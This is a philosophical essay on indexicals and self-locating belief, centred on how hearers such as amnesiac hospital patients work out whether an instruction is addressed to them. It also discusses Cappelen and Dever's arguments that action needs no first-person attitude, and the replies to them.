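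The word "you", like a description, can leave listeners unsure who is meant. It is the opening example of an indexical in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indexicals*. David Kaplan called the part of an indexical's meaning that stays the same across contexts its character. The character of "you" is roughly the rule that the word refers to whoever the speaker is addressing. All three patients know this rule, so they can infer that the person the doctor is addressing must not drink, but none of them knows whether he is that person.

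The word "I" doesn't cause this trouble for the person who says it. Cooper (2008), in *Nozick, Parfit, and Platonic Glasses*, reports that Robert Nozick explained "I" as "the producer of this very token", where a token is one particular utterance, and added that a speaker who refers to himself this way does so "from the inside". By analogy, "you" would be "the person this very token is for". But while a speaker can hardly fail to notice that he is producing a token, a hearer would hear the same thing if it were for the man in the next bed.

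The amnesia hardly matters if the announcement is addressed to "everyone". Weber points out in *Centered Communication* that if everything is F, it follows that I am F. He adds that such a premise doesn't distinguish the hearer from anybody else. The patients can therefore use it without knowing who they are. Ordinary speakers, though, seldom mean absolutely everyone. The doctor doesn't mean the nurse in the corridor, who hears the announcement and keeps drinking her tea. A patient still needs to believe that he belongs to the group the doctor has in mind, but for that he only needs to know that he is a patient here. The drawback of this wording is that B and C go thirsty for no medical reason.

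### Why the hearer cannot just copy the speaker's belief

It is natural to think of communication as handing over a belief. The doctor believes something and puts it into words, the patient understands and trusts the doctor, and then the patient believes the same thing. Weber calls this the FedEx model, because the content of the speaker's belief arrives in the hearer's mind like a parcel. The model consists of two principles:

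1. What an utterance expresses is the content of a belief the speaker has.
2. What an utterance expresses is also the content of a belief the hearer acquires.

Suppose a woman tells her friend, "I have Groat's disease." On Lewis's theory, she ascribes to herself the property of having the disease. If the friend acquired a belief with the same content, the friend would think that she herself had the disease. The copying model counts this bizarre outcome as a success, and counts it as a failure if the friend instead learns that the speaker has the disease, as she should.

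The same problem arises on the ward when the doctor says "You must not drink". The doctor believes "The patient I am talking to must not drink." If Patient A copied that belief, he would think that he was talking to a patient who must not drink. He needs to believe "I must not drink", which the doctor doesn't believe and would be mistaken to believe.

"Patient A must not drink" is different because it expresses an ordinary proposition, which the doctor and all three patients can believe, so the patients can copy the doctor's belief unchanged. But each patient still has to find out whether he is Patient A to know whether he must put down his glass.

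Some philosophers, including Stalnaker, have taken the clash as a reason to doubt Lewis's theory of belief, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy emphasises that the difficulty arises for other theories too. On Perry's theory, for example, when the woman tells her friend about her illness, she is in the belief state that goes with "I have Groat's disease", and her friend should not enter the same state.

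### Recentring

Weber keeps the first principle of the copying model and drops the second. The speaker does express her own belief, but the hearer forms a different one, which he works out from what the speaker said together with what he believes about how he is related to the speaker. Weber calls this recentring. Applied to "You must not drink", it goes like this:

1. The patient hears the words.
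2. He understands them and trusts the doctor, so he believes that the person the doctor is addressing must not drink.
3. He believes that he is the person the doctor is addressing.
4. He concludes that he must not drink.

All three patients complete the first two steps, and all three get stuck at the third. That step is the membership belief.

A hearer can always think of the speaker as the person who produced the words he is now hearing. So each patient can at least conclude, "I am listening to someone whose addressee must not drink." This belief is about himself and is true, but it is also true of the other two patients and the nurse in the corridor, so it doesn't help any of them decide whether to drink.

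Often the hearer needs a closer relation than this, which ordinary conversation provides automatically. In one of Weber's examples, two people are walking through a minefield in fog and one calls out, "There is a mine over here." The other can't see exactly where her companion is, but she can tell from his voice that he is close, and concludes that there is a mine near her. If the warning came from a loudspeaker on a pole, with her companion at a microphone somewhere else in the minefield, she would know only that there was a mine near him. The doctor's loudspeaker similarly removes a cue to whom she means by "you". Someone at the bedside could look at Patient A while saying the word, and he would see that she meant him.

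Lewis's two gods are worse off than the patients in this respect. According to Weber, nobody could simply tell them which mountain each lives on, because neither god perceives the world from any particular place. If a voice said "You live on the tallest mountain", each god would know that the voice had spoken, and where, but not whether it was speaking to him. The patients do perceive the ward from a particular place, so a nurse could end Patient A's uncertainty by touching him on the shoulder and saying "you", because he would feel the touch.

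Weber defends his model against the objection that four steps are too many for a hearer to go through whenever someone speaks to him. He replies that the model isn't meant to describe conscious reasoning, and that most of the work is trivial because speakers and hearers are usually in much the same place at the same time. The example of the patients supports him on this point, since people do stop and think about whom the speaker meant when the third step is hard.

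Disagreement is a more serious difficulty. If one woman says "I have Groat's disease" and another replies "I don't have Groat's disease", they aren't disagreeing, although one ascribes to herself a property that the other denies having. They are disagreeing if the reply is "You don't have Groat's disease". Comparing what the two utterances express gives the wrong answer in both cases. Weber proposes instead comparing the belief a person expresses in her own utterance with the belief she would acquire by accepting the other person's. In the first exchange, the first woman expresses the belief "I have it" and would acquire the belief "The person I am talking to doesn't", which is compatible with it. In the second, she would acquire the belief "I don't have it", which is not.

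The proposal also gives the right result for the patients on the ward. Suppose two patients each announce "I am Patient A." They plainly disagree, even though each uses the same words to ascribe the same property to himself. If one accepted what the other said, he would have to believe that both of them were Patient A, and he knows that there is only one.

### Other ways to repair the copying model

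Sarah Moss keeps the idea that a speaker passes a belief to a hearer, but allows only ordinary beliefs to be passed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this approach decentring. Suppose Andy tells his friend Mike, "My pants are on fire." Andy passes on the ordinary belief that Andy's pants are on fire. Andy is certain that he is Andy, so for him this belief goes together with "My pants are on fire." For Mike it goes together with "The man talking to me has burning pants." Each draws his own conclusion privately, after the ordinary belief has been communicated.

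This works in general only if everybody has, for each of his self-locating beliefs, an ordinary proposition that he is certain is true if and only if the belief is. Suppose that the patients, like Lingens, know every ordinary fact about their world. Each patient then has three centred worlds open to him, and "I must not drink" is true at only one of them. Since all three share the same possible world, no ordinary proposition can stand in for that belief. Stalnaker, who takes a similar approach, accepts that it commits him to haecceitism.

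Real patients could usually tell themselves apart. If one of them has just sneezed and knows that nobody else has, "The man who sneezed must not drink" can stand in for "I must not drink". Part of what he doesn't know is then an ordinary fact, whether the man who sneezed is Patient A. A defender of decentring could reasonably say that the theory is about conversations between people like this, and that nobody should expect communication to go smoothly between men who can't tell themselves apart.

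A patient would be better off still if he could combine an ordinary fact with a belief about where he was, as Lingens did when he saw the red chair. Suppose he knew that he was in bed one and was unsure only whether the hospital had put Patient A in bed one or bed two. If he heard an announcement that Patient A was in bed one, he could conclude that he was Patient A.

Andy Egan's approach, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls restriction, lets speakers pass on only some self-locating beliefs. Hearers can usually copy "We are in Amsterdam" and "It's getting hot in here" safely, because they are usually in the same city and room as the speaker. Copying "I am fifty years old" is usually unsafe, because the hearer is probably a different age. A nurse on the ward could pass on "It's getting hot in here" unchanged to all three patients. If the doctor said it over the loudspeaker,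 the patients would be wrong to copy it, because the doctor's office is on another floor.

This approach also helps explain why "everyone" is much easier to use than a name. If the nurse were fasting too and said "We must all leave the water alone", each patient could copy her belief unchanged. But "I must not drink" is true of one patient and false of the other two, so nobody could broadcast that belief to the ward.

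Stephan Torre and Dilip Ninan use centred worlds with several people marked in them. To describe what Andy tells Mike, we list all the cases ⟨w, t, ⟨i₁, i₂⟩⟩ in which i₁ is addressing i₂ and i₁'s pants are on fire. The list describes the conversation as a whole. Andy takes himself to be i₁ and Mike takes himself to be i₂, so each gets the right belief about himself from the same list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a way to carry out recentring, since the two men still end up with different but matching beliefs.

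For the ward, we could represent the doctor and the three patients as ⟨d, a, b, c⟩ and say that a must not drink. Every patient could accept this, but to turn it into a belief about himself, a patient would have to know whether he was a, b or c. The notation is a neat way to record what the doctor has told everyone, but in using it we assume that the hearers already know their places in it.

Weber's approach is the most useful of these for thinking about instructions, because it treats the hearer's belief about his own relation to the speaker as a separate step. The other approaches also need such a belief: in Moss's, it is one of the things the hearer is certain of, and in Torre and Ninan's, it is his knowledge of which position is his.

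### Instructions as entries on a to-do list

Weber's examples are all assertions. The doctor might instead have used an imperative, "Don't drink!", which isn't true or false and so doesn't straightforwardly express a belief. The linguist Paul Portner proposed in 2004 that an imperative stands for a property, such as not drinking, and that uttering it adds this property to the addressee's to-do list. An assertion instead adds a proposition to what everyone in the conversation takes for granted. The participants share these propositions, but each has his own to-do list. On this account, a participant acts rationally to the extent that he tries to have the properties on his list.

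Portner's proposal fits well with Lewis's theory, in which the object of a belief is also a property. Weber considers a version of his own model in which an utterance expresses what the hearer comes to believe, but prefers not to adopt it because speakers ought to believe what they assert. That objection doesn't apply to Portner's proposal, since a doctor who says "Don't drink!" isn't asserting anything.

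The proposal extends to "Everybody stand up". The subject is no longer "you", but the speaker still means the people she is addressing, as we can see from "Everybody pick up your coat", where "your" refers to each of them in turn. The property of standing up goes on every addressee's list. Ten addressees would have the same entry but do different things to comply, since each has to get himself to his feet. We shouldn't instead list the property of being in a room where everybody is standing, because anyone with that entry would also have to get the others to stand.

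Portner's account makes it easy to describe what the patients don't know if the doctor says, "Patient A, don't drink!" There are three lists, headed A, B and C. Every patient knows that "not drinking" is on list A and that the other two lists are empty, but none of them knows which list is his own. The account explains what it takes for a hearer to comply with an imperative once it is on his list, but assumes that he can tell when it is.

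"Patient A must not drink", the doctor's original wording, is grammatically an assertion. Everyone who hears it learns of a requirement on Patient A, and people other than Patient A can act on it. The nurse can come in from the corridor and take his glass away. One of the patients could even call out, "Did you hear that, Patient A?", just as the shopper wanted to warn the man with the torn sack.

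### When an unsure hearer should comply

None of the patients believes he is Patient A, but none can rule it out. If they followed only instructions they believed were addressed to them, all three would drink, putting Patient A's operation at risk. Like the visitor choosing between the two stairs, they can do better by weighing how likely it is that the instruction is for them.

Let p be a hearer's credence that he is the person addressed. If he is, he gains B by complying. If he isn't, complying costs him C for nothing. On average he gains by complying when

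- pB > (1 − p)C
- which is the same as p(B + C) > C
- and therefore as p > C/(B + C)

The last line gives a threshold. A hearer whose credence is above it should comply, and one whose credence is below it needn't.

Suppose that going without water costs any patient 1, in discomfort, and that drinking costs Patient A 30 and the others nothing.

| | He is Patient A | He is Patient B or C |
|---|---|---|
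| He leaves the water alone | 1 | 1 |
| He drinks | 30 | 0 |

If he is Patient A, leaving the water alone makes him better off by 29, so B is 29. If he isn't, it makes him worse off by 1, so C is 1. The threshold is 1/(29 + 1), or 1/30. The patients have nothing to tell them apart, so each might give himself a one in three chance of being Patient A, though philosophers dispute whether he has to divide his credence evenly. Drinking then has an expected loss of 10, against 1 for leaving the water alone, so all three leave it alone without knowing which of them is Patient A.

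They behave as they would have if the doctor had said "everyone", but for a different reason. Each abstains because he might be Patient A. If one of them became certain that he was Patient C, he would drink. None of them believes that the instruction is for him, but each still relies on his credence in "I am Patient A", which is a self-locating attitude.

The calculation applies Lewis's decision theory for centred worlds, with a third of the patient's credence on each of the three centres. New evidence changes it in the ordinary way. Suppose one patient finds a scar on his knee, and he knows that A and B have such scars and C doesn't. He rules out being C, and his credence that he is A rises to a half. His odds of being Patient A start at 1 to 2, and they would have to fall below 1 to 29 before he should drink. That takes evidence against being A that is more than 14.5 times as likely if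 he is B or C as it is if he is A, and a vague memory of being promised breakfast probably wouldn't be that strong.

The patient could also ask a nurse which patient he is. If he found out for certain, he would go thirsty only if he was Patient A, which would reduce his expected loss from 1 to 1/3. Finding out is therefore worth up to 2/3 to him. He should press the call button if pressing it and waiting for a nurse would mean a loss of 0.5, but if the loss would be 0.8, he should leave the water alone without asking.

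The size of the audience also matters. On a ward with forty amnesiacs, one of whom is Patient A, each patient's credence that he is Patient A would be 1/40. This is below the threshold, so all forty would drink, including Patient A. Drinking is bad for him, but the arithmetic is correct, since the total loss would be 30 if all forty drank and 40 if all abstained. With fewer than thirty patients, the total loss would be lower if all abstained. To protect Patient A on the ward of forty, a doctor would have to give the patients a way to tell who they were, or send a nurse to remove Patient A's glass.

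Van Leeuwen's amnesiac at the airport can use the same formula. Suppose walking to the counter would lose him 1 unit of utility and ignoring the call would lose John Perry 50, perhaps because the airline would give away his seat. Then B is 49, C is 1, and the threshold is 1/50. If he knows only that he is one of two hundred people in the departure hall, his credence that he is John Perry is 1/200 and he should stay where he is. Once he touches his beard and sees that he is one of four white-bearded philosophers near Gate 27A, his credence is 1/4 and he should get up. He can go to the counter before working out that he is John Perry, and ask the staff to look at his passport.

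## François and acting without recognising oneself

The patients on the ward could act without believing that the doctor meant them, but each still relied on some credence in a thought beginning with "I". Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue in *The Inessential Indexical* (2013) that action does not require even this, or any other self-locating attitude. Their main example is François, who ducks under a table to avoid a bullet.

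### Why François ducks

*Action Without the First Person Perspective* (Cappelen and Dever, 2017) gives two explanations of what François does. The personal explanation is the kind Perry's readers would expect. The impersonal one cites only beliefs and desires that contain no "I", "here" or "now".

| | Personal explanation | Impersonal explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | François is about to be shot | François is about to be shot |
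| Belief | I am François | (nothing) |
| Belief, inferred | I am about to be shot | (nothing) |
| Desire | That I not be shot | That François not be shot |
| Belief | If I get under the table, I won't be shot | If François gets under the table, he won't be shot |
| Action | I get under the table | François gets under the table |

The impersonal explanation leaves out the belief that links François to his name and the conclusion he draws from that belief. In the remaining lines, it replaces "I" with his name. Anais, a woman across the room, could have every belief and desire in the right-hand column.

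Cappelen and Dever argue against the essentiality thesis, understood as the claim that impersonal explanations of action are always incomplete because they lack something indexical. The thesis covers every possible action, so one complete impersonal explanation would refute it. Cappelen and Dever can therefore accept that the messy shopper stopped because he came to think "I am making a mess", and that confusion about who one is often affects what one does. They can also accept that François has plenty of thoughts about himself. They claim only that his ducking could have a full explanation that doesn't mention those thoughts.

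Many readers will feel that the explanation in the right-hand column is missing a line. Cappelen and Dever don't want the dispute to depend on conflicting judgements about which explanations are good, so they describe several ways an agent might work that would make the shorter explanation sufficient.

### The action inventory

In the action inventory model, an agent's beliefs and desires are all in the third person, and so are the intentions they produce. The agent also has an inventory of the actions he can perform. He keeps comparing his intentions with his inventory, and when he notices a match, he acts. An intention that matches nothing in the inventory leads to no action. François and Anais can both intend that François get under the table, but only François moves, because only he has that action in his inventory.

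Suppose the restaurant manager announces over a loudspeaker, "Everyone at a window table must get under it." François is at a window table and Anais is standing behind the bar. Both know who is sitting where, and both want people to follow the instruction. Each can reason as follows:

1. Everyone at a window table is to get under it.
2. François is at a window table.
3. So François is to get under his table.

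This is the reasoning of the visitor on floor six, with a name in place of "I". The second line is still a belief about who belongs to the addressed class, but the receptionist, the manager or anybody else could share it. François and Anais both form the intention that François get under his table, and the inventory determines which of them acts. The right person acts without anyone thinking "The manager means me."

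The manager makes a second announcement: "Everyone at a window table must have the lamp on it switched off." Each lamp has a switch on its table and another behind the bar, and pressing either one toggles the lamp.

| Intention that both form | Can François do it? | Can Anais do it? | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| François gets under his table | Yes | No | François gets under it, and Anais's intention idles |
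| The lamp on François's table goes off | Yes, with the switch on the table | Yes, with the switch behind the bar | Both press, and the lamp stays on |

The second instruction was for the people at the window tables, but the inventory doesn't exclude Anais, because she can do what François can do. The model picks out everyone who can produce a result. That group matches the instruction's intended recipients only if nobody else can produce it.

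We could repair the example by building the agent into the intention, so that both of them intend that François switch off the lamp. Anais can't perform that action even if she has a switch. The repair works, but it requires hearers always to turn an instruction into intentions about particular people. Cappelen and Dever also rely on explanations in which the agent's attitudes aren't about the agent at all, and the repair can't be applied to those.

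Lingens, the amnesiac in the library, presents another difficulty. He reads that Lingens should report to the desk and would like Lingens to do so. "Lingens reports to the desk" is something he can do, since he is Lingens. Presumably he doesn't go because he hasn't noticed the match between what he wants and what he can do. If noticing it means coming to believe "That is one of the things I can do", then the model contains a self-locating belief after all. If it is only a mechanical comparison, Lingens should walk to the desk as soon as he has read the notice, but an amnesiac wouldn't do that.

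Cappelen and Dever can accept that second result. They offer the model as a proof of concept, to show one way action could work, and say that readers who took it for a theory of human action misunderstood its purpose. They also choose examples in which nobody is confused about who he is. They need only show that a creature whose intentions take effect mechanically is possible, even if amnesia in such a creature would look very strange to us.

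### The helpful god

Cappelen and Dever's next model comes from occasionalism, the doctrine that God directly causes every event and objects cause nothing. When Jones wants a beer and believes there is beer in the refrigerator, God sees this and sends Jones to the refrigerator. Such a world would look just like ours to an observer, and they think Jones acts in it as much as anyone does in ours.

Suppose the god of this world is helpful. François believes that François is in danger and wants François to be out of danger, and that is enough for the god to send him under the table. A less helpful god would wait until François also believed "I am François". A more demanding god would wait until François knew, rather than merely believed, that François was in danger. Nobody would conclude from the demanding god that all action requires knowledge. Cappelen and Dever think the less helpful god gives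 us no better reason to conclude that all action requires thoughts about oneself.

The model easily handles both announcements in the restaurant. The god knows who is at a window table and whose beliefs are whose, so he can move François's hand to the switch and keep Anais's still. But he can do this only because he keeps track of which believer is which person, and we had assigned that role to François's belief "I am François". Cappelen and Dever intend this substitution. Their general recipe is to take any theory of action that includes self-locating attitudes, remove those attitudes, and let a god do whatever they did.

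This recipe invites suspicion because a god could stand in for almost any belief. Cappelen and Dever mention a being whose belief that two and two make four, together with a desire for a sandwich, reliably causes it to scratch its nose. If that counted as action, it would be trivial that action needs no particular kind of belief. They don't rest their case on this being, because many philosophers hold that beliefs and desires must cause an action in the right way. François is a better example because his beliefs and desires at least give somebody a reason to make sure he ducks.

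Even so, someone moved by the god may not be following an instruction. The helpful god could send Lingens to the desk while he, not knowing that he is Lingens, still hoped somebody would tell Lingens about the notice. He would wonder why he was walking there. He would have done what the notice required, but I doubt we would say he had followed it. Cappelen and Dever would probably reply that this case involves confusion about identity, and François isn't confused. That would protect their counterexample, but it would then show very little about hearers who are unsure whether an instruction is for them.

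The god may also need to think about himself to act. Cappelen and Dever answer that this wouldn't matter, since François would still act without thinking about himself. They add that a god might act just by intending that there be a beer on the table, without thinking about himself or any hands.

### Robbie the robot

Robbie is the most persuasive model because nothing about him is supernatural. His builders start with basic movements, each triggered by current along a wire, and combine them into routines such as lifting and walking. They then give him cameras, microphones and a satellite positioning signal. He uses these to build a map of the world centred on the middle of the earth, where he appears as one more object, labelled "R".

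To put a book on a table, Robbie finds the book nearest to R and runs the routines that close the gap between R and the book. Other routines then bring his arms into contact with the book and move it to the table. Cappelen and Dever accept that so far he may only be following commands, so they add goals, in the form of maps of how the world should be. Robbie compares these with his map of how the world is and starts changing the world to match. They see no reason to deny that he now acts, though in their view nothing in him amounts to knowing which object he is.

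Suppose a warehouse operator broadcasts, "Every robot in the east bay is to put a book on the table." Robbie's map shows R in the east bay, so his program adds the goal that R has put a book on the table, and he carries it out. He needs the information that R is in the east bay, which any other robot could have, but nothing corresponding to "I am in the east bay".

Suppose the builders copy Robbie's software into a second robot in the west bay and forget to change the label. The copy also finds R on its map, in the east bay, and adds the same goal. It works out the route from R to the nearest book, but follows that route from its own position in the west bay and hits a shelf. Both robots have the same map and the same goal, and the label "R" stands for Robbie on both maps, but the copy's program turns the second robot's wheels.

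A defender of the essentiality thesis can therefore say that "R" is Robbie's word for himself. It plays the role for him that "Tarzan" plays for Tarzan, since whatever Robbie records under it guides his own movements. Cappelen and Dever reply that we could call any kind of belief that is sufficient to produce action "first-personal", but the essentiality thesis would then be true by definition, and uninteresting.

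They also point out that Robbie could manage without the label. If his arms were fixed in place, his builders could program them to close whenever a book reached a certain position, and he would only need to keep track of books. He could then obey "Every robot with a book in reach is to lift it" without any representation of himself. But if the operator wanted only the robots in the east bay to lift their books, this simpler Robbie could not tell whether he was one of them. His builders would have to install the program only in the east bay robots beforehand.

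I think Robbie's case makes it hard to believe that every possible action requires a self-locating belief in any demanding sense. Action without such a belief requires some reliable connection between the object on the map and the body that moves.

### Companies that act

A further argument uses agents that already exist. Cappelen and Dever, in *Acting Without Me*, put it in two premises and a conclusion:

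1. Corporations do not have self-locating mental states.
2. Corporations can act.
3. So self-locating mental states are not essential for action.

In support of the first premise, they consider several accounts of what makes a thought self-locating and find that none fits a company such as Apple. On one account, such thoughts represent where things are in relation to the thinker, but it isn't clear that Apple is anywhere in particular. On another, such thoughts help guide the thinker's body, but Apple has no body in the ordinary sense. On a third, such thoughts come from ways of learning that can inform a person only about himself. Apple may have its own way of learning its profits, but it could act on the figure just as well if it had to read it in the *Wall Street Journal*.

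The second premise is the weaker one. A critic can agree that Apple releases phones and dismisses employees but deny that these are really actions. Cappelen and Dever reply that we say Apple dismissed someone unfairly or capriciously, and we blame it, whereas nobody says that a refrigerator capriciously lowered the temperature. They also argue that a company's actions can't simply be inferred from what its members want. In one of their examples, every member of the board wants Apple to keep its prices high. But each member believes that the others hate him and will vote against whatever he supports, so he speaks and votes for a price cut. The vote is unanimous, and Apple cuts its prices.

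Their other reply is that we might have turned out to be corporations ourselves. Scientists could have discovered that whenever a person decides to move a hand, the decision goes as an order to a "hand division" of tiny employees who pull the tendons. We wouldn't then conclude that nobody had ever acted, so, the argument goes, being organised like that can't rule out action.

But Cappelen and Dever allow that the person at the top in this story has complex mental states, including intentions. The story shows that someone who forms intentions can leave others to carry them out. Critics doubt that Apple acts when there may be no one at the top, and the story doesn't show that it does.

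An obvious objection is that Apple acts only because its employees do, and they have self-locating beliefs. Cappelen and Dever answer that this gives up the original thesis, since it requires only that somebody involved have such beliefs. They also ask why the employees inside Apple would need them. The supermarket story persuaded people that Perry needed a new belief about himself, but nobody would have accepted that a gnome inside him needed one. We could also replace the employees with computers.

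Rules for companies are usually addressed to a class, such as "Every company with more than 250 employees must publish its pay figures." Apple can comply if a file in its offices records how many people Apple employs and somebody has the job of checking it against the rule. The file contains nothing like "I", so the reasoning is the same as in the restaurant case, with "Apple" in place of "François".

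Cappelen and Dever also imagine a company whose policy is never to keep information about itself. It could still buy cheap materials, because it knows what phones are made of and wants them to sell. But it couldn't find out that the rule about pay figures applied to it. It would comply only if someone else, such as an outside lawyer, had that information and acted on it. A company can do a great deal without representing itself, but to follow a rule addressed to a class, it needs some record of whether it belongs to that class.

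### Torre on abilities nobody knows about

Stephan Torre objects to the inventory model with a case that Cappelen and Dever quote at length. David's trousers catch fire, and Susan, who is nearby, sees it happen. David stops, drops and rolls, while Susan runs for the fire extinguisher. According to the model, they act differently because only David can make it the case that David stops, drops and rolls.

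Torre then removes that difference. Suppose that, unknown to Susan, her neurons have a wireless connection to the part of David's brain that controls his movements, so she too could make him roll. Her impersonal beliefs and desires match his, and the action is now in her inventory, but she still runs for the extinguisher. In Torre's words, the "action switchboard appears to have malfunctioned". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scepticism About Essential Indexicality & Agency*, the objection is that Susan must not only have the action available but also believe that it is one of her own available actions.

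Cappelen and Dever first point out that, even if Torre were right, it would follow only that explaining at least one of the two actions requires a self-locating attitude. Explaining other actions might not require one.

Cappelen and Dever then deny that people must believe they can do something to do it. A runner near the end of an ultramarathon may be convinced that she can't finish and finish anyway. So suppose David doesn't believe that he can stop, drop and roll. He and Susan now have the same abilities and, they say, the same attitudes, including self-locating ones. He could still roll while she called for help. If so, self-locating attitudes don't explain the difference either, and Torre's theory has the same gap he found in theirs.

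The point about the runner is good, but I don't think David and Susan have the same attitudes. As Torre describes him, David believes that his own trousers are on fire, and Susan doesn't believe that hers are. Cappelen and Dever complain that their opponents always discover one more self-locating difference, but this one was in the story from the beginning. We can remove it by supposing that David doesn't realise the burning trousers are his. But then he is like the man who sees a stranger's trousers burning in a window's reflection, and we would no longer expect him to roll.

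Cappelen and Dever also suggest habit as a positive explanation. Babies flail about, stumble on some of their abilities and come to use the ones that have worked, without needing beliefs about them. Two people may both be able to wiggle their ears, though only one is in the habit of trying. Susan has never moved David's body by wireless, so it doesn't occur to her to try. They concede that her inaction would be more puzzling if she were a practising magician.

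Habit explains why hidden abilities stay unused, but it doesn't explain the lamp case, because Anais presses the switches behind the bar every evening. If she holds back when the manager makes the announcement, it will be because she realises it is for other people.

### Ninan on doing the same thing

Dilip Ninan considers actions that more than one person can perform. Suppose a bear attacks the first of two hikers. Only he can perform the action "the first hiker curls up", so the inventory explains why only he performs it. But both hikers can curl up, and they have the same impersonal beliefs and desires, so Ninan asks why only one of them does.

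Cappelen and Dever reply that "curling up" is a type of action, and that nobody should expect people with the same attitudes to perform all the same types of action. For example, two people with the same beliefs and desires might differ in whether they do something dangerous because only one of them is standing somewhere dangerous. They think a good theory need only predict types that include the agent, such as "François ducks", from a person's beliefs, desires and available actions taken together.

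Ninan's way of grouping actions is more natural for instructions. When the manager tells everyone at a window table to get down, she gives them all one thing to do, and if ten people get down, we say they all did it. Portner's account of imperatives also puts the same entry on each person's to-do list. Cappelen and Dever would have to say she asked for ten different actions, one from each person.

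They do offer a way to get nearly the pattern Ninan wants. We could group people by their beliefs and desires with the agent left out, so that everyone who believes of himself that he is in danger falls into one group. But that group would include a man who sees himself in a mirror and thinks "He is in danger" without recognising himself. He would shout a warning while the others ducked. To exclude him, we would have to mention how he thinks of himself, which is the difference Perry and Lewis were trying to describe.

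In *De Se Attitudes and Action*, Ninan (2019) sets the essentiality thesis aside. He argues that even if every action required a self-locating belief, that wouldn't tell us much about the object of such a belief. He is more interested in a contrast. Carl wants to visit Mark Twain's grave and believes that Twain is buried in Elmira, which gives him a motive to go there. Diane can have a belief that is true in the same circumstances as Carl's and that would motivate her in the same way if she shared his desire.

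A bear is chasing Al, who believes "If I roll up in a ball, the bear will leave." Betty can have a belief that is true in the same circumstances, such as "If Al rolls up in a ball, the bear will leave." But no such belief would lead her to roll up in a ball, given only that she wants the bear to leave and knows who she is. Al's belief therefore differs from Carl's, because nobody else can have a belief that is both true in the same circumstances as Al's and motivates the same action.

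This argument would hold even if Cappelen and Dever were right about Robbie and the helpful god, because it concerns the difference between Al and Betty and doesn't require every possible agent to resemble them.

### Bermúdez on thinking one is someone else

José Luis Bermúdez attacks the impersonal explanation directly. His argument has three premises:

1. An explanation doesn't correctly reconstruct an agent's reasoning if someone could have every attitude it cites and not perform the action.
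2. Someone who has every attitude in an impersonal explanation won't act if she believes that she isn't the person it refers to.
3. For any impersonal explanation, someone could have all the attitudes it cites and believe this.

Impersonal explanations of action are always incomplete. Suppose François is convinced that he is Marcel. He believes that François is about to be shot and would be safe under the table, and he wants François not to be shot. He calls out, "François, get down!" but stays in his chair, because he doesn't realise that he is François.

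Cappelen and Dever object that not every impersonal explanation refers to the agent. In another of their examples, Herman believes that Nora is in danger and that she will be safe if the door is closed. He wants her not to be hurt, so he closes the door. These attitudes aren't about Herman, so a failure to recognise himself in them can't keep him from acting. According to the abstract of *Temporal indexicals are essential* (2018), Morgan agrees that this is a weakness in Bermúdez's argument and finds a better argument in beliefs about time.

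The example of Nora is good because it doesn't matter who closes the door, which is also why it isn't a good model for instructions. If the manager had told Herman to close the door, a waiter standing beside it could have had all of Herman's attitudes and closed it himself. Nora would have been just as safe, but Herman wouldn't have done what he was told. As with the lamp, an explanation that doesn't mention the agent can't account for why this agent acted and a bystander left it to him.

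Cappelen and Dever also object to the first premise, which they think would rule out nearly every explanation of action. Alex picks up a glass because she wants water and believes there is water in it. She could have had the same desire and belief while tied to her chair, and then she wouldn't have picked it up. That doesn't make the explanation a bad one, because explanations of action assume normal conditions.

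Bermúdez could reply by restricting his premises to normal conditions. Cappelen and Dever then ask why being wrong about who one is should count as normal. Alex also wouldn't pick up the glass if she believed that doing so would cause everyone on earth to be tortured, but nobody infers that a full explanation of her drinking must include the belief that no torture will follow.

The two beliefs affect action differently, though. If Alex believes that lifting the glass will cause torture, she still has her reason to lift it, but a far stronger reason outweighs it. When François thinks he is Marcel, nothing outweighs his reason to keep François safe, and he acts on it by shouting. His belief about who he is affects what that reason leads him to do, so this belief is a more natural part of the explanation than a belief about torture.

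Bermúdez also asks why anyone would claim a raffle prize without ever having considered that the winning ticket might be his own. Cappelen and Dever answer that Alex doesn't need to have considered whether lifting a glass causes torture, and that people don't normally stop to ask whether the hands they see are their own. That seems right about hands, but the raffle is harder for them, because the winner is picked out by a description that he may have no idea he fits. If he has never looked at his ticket, he won't go to collect the prize when he learns that the holder of number 417 should.

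According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, other philosophers defend the essentiality thesis by arguing that practical reasoning is about what one will do oneself, and that it ends in an intention which only one's own action can satisfy. An intention that François duck isn't of that sort, since François could regard it as somebody else's business. The encyclopedia points out that the alternative to "that François duck" might be simply "to duck", which mentions nobody, rather than "that I duck". Portner describes what an imperative adds to a hearer's list in the same way. If Portner is right, the hearer's intention needn't contain "I", but the hearer still needs to know that the entry is on his own list.

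### Three claims that are easy to run together

The dispute over François is about whether every possible action requires a self-locating belief. Two separate questions are whether human action usually requires one and whether someone needs one to follow an instruction as his own.

Robbie's case gives us good reason to reject the claim about every possible action, unless we count his label as a self-locating representation. If we do, his case doesn't refute the claim, but the claim tells us little. Simon Prosser, however, argues in *Why are indexicals essential?* that self-locating representations are essential for common kinds of action and perhaps for all.

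Cappelen and Dever say that the question about human action is empirical and that philosophers can't answer it by thinking about how they move their fingers. They suspect that much of what we do is impersonal. An experienced driver whose car skids simply corrects its course, and they doubt that she first thinks about her arms or even the steering wheel.

In an opposing example, Perry argues that to press the buttons on a fax machine, he had to know where they were in relation to him, not just where they were in the room. Cappelen and Dever would agree that his fingers had to be in the right relation to the buttons, but not that he had to represent that relation. A baseball player who catches a fly ball must run so that the tangent of the ball's angle of elevation changes at a constant rate, but few players have any beliefs about tangents. Similarly, Perry may not have needed a belief about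 where the buttons were relative to him. Only research on people could show whether he had one.

The claim about instructions is narrower, and the visitor on floor six, whom we can call Martin, helps us assess it. Having miscounted the landings, he thinks "I am on floor five", and he would also say that Martin is on floor five. That second belief alone can explain why he went to the west stair. So he needs a membership belief to apply the notice, but it might be an impersonal one, "Martin is on floor six". Most failures to recognise that an instruction applies to oneself are like this, and Cappelen and Dever can explain them as well as anyone.

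Cappelen and Dever have more trouble with Lingens and with the man who watched himself on the corridor monitor. Each has a true belief that would put him in the addressed class, yet leaves the instruction to somebody else. When they discuss François, Cappelen and Dever can set these cases aside as abnormal, because people are rarely wrong about their own names. But instructions addressed to a class often use descriptions, like "the owner of the blue car" or "anyone who ate the fish", and it is normal not to realise that one fits a description.

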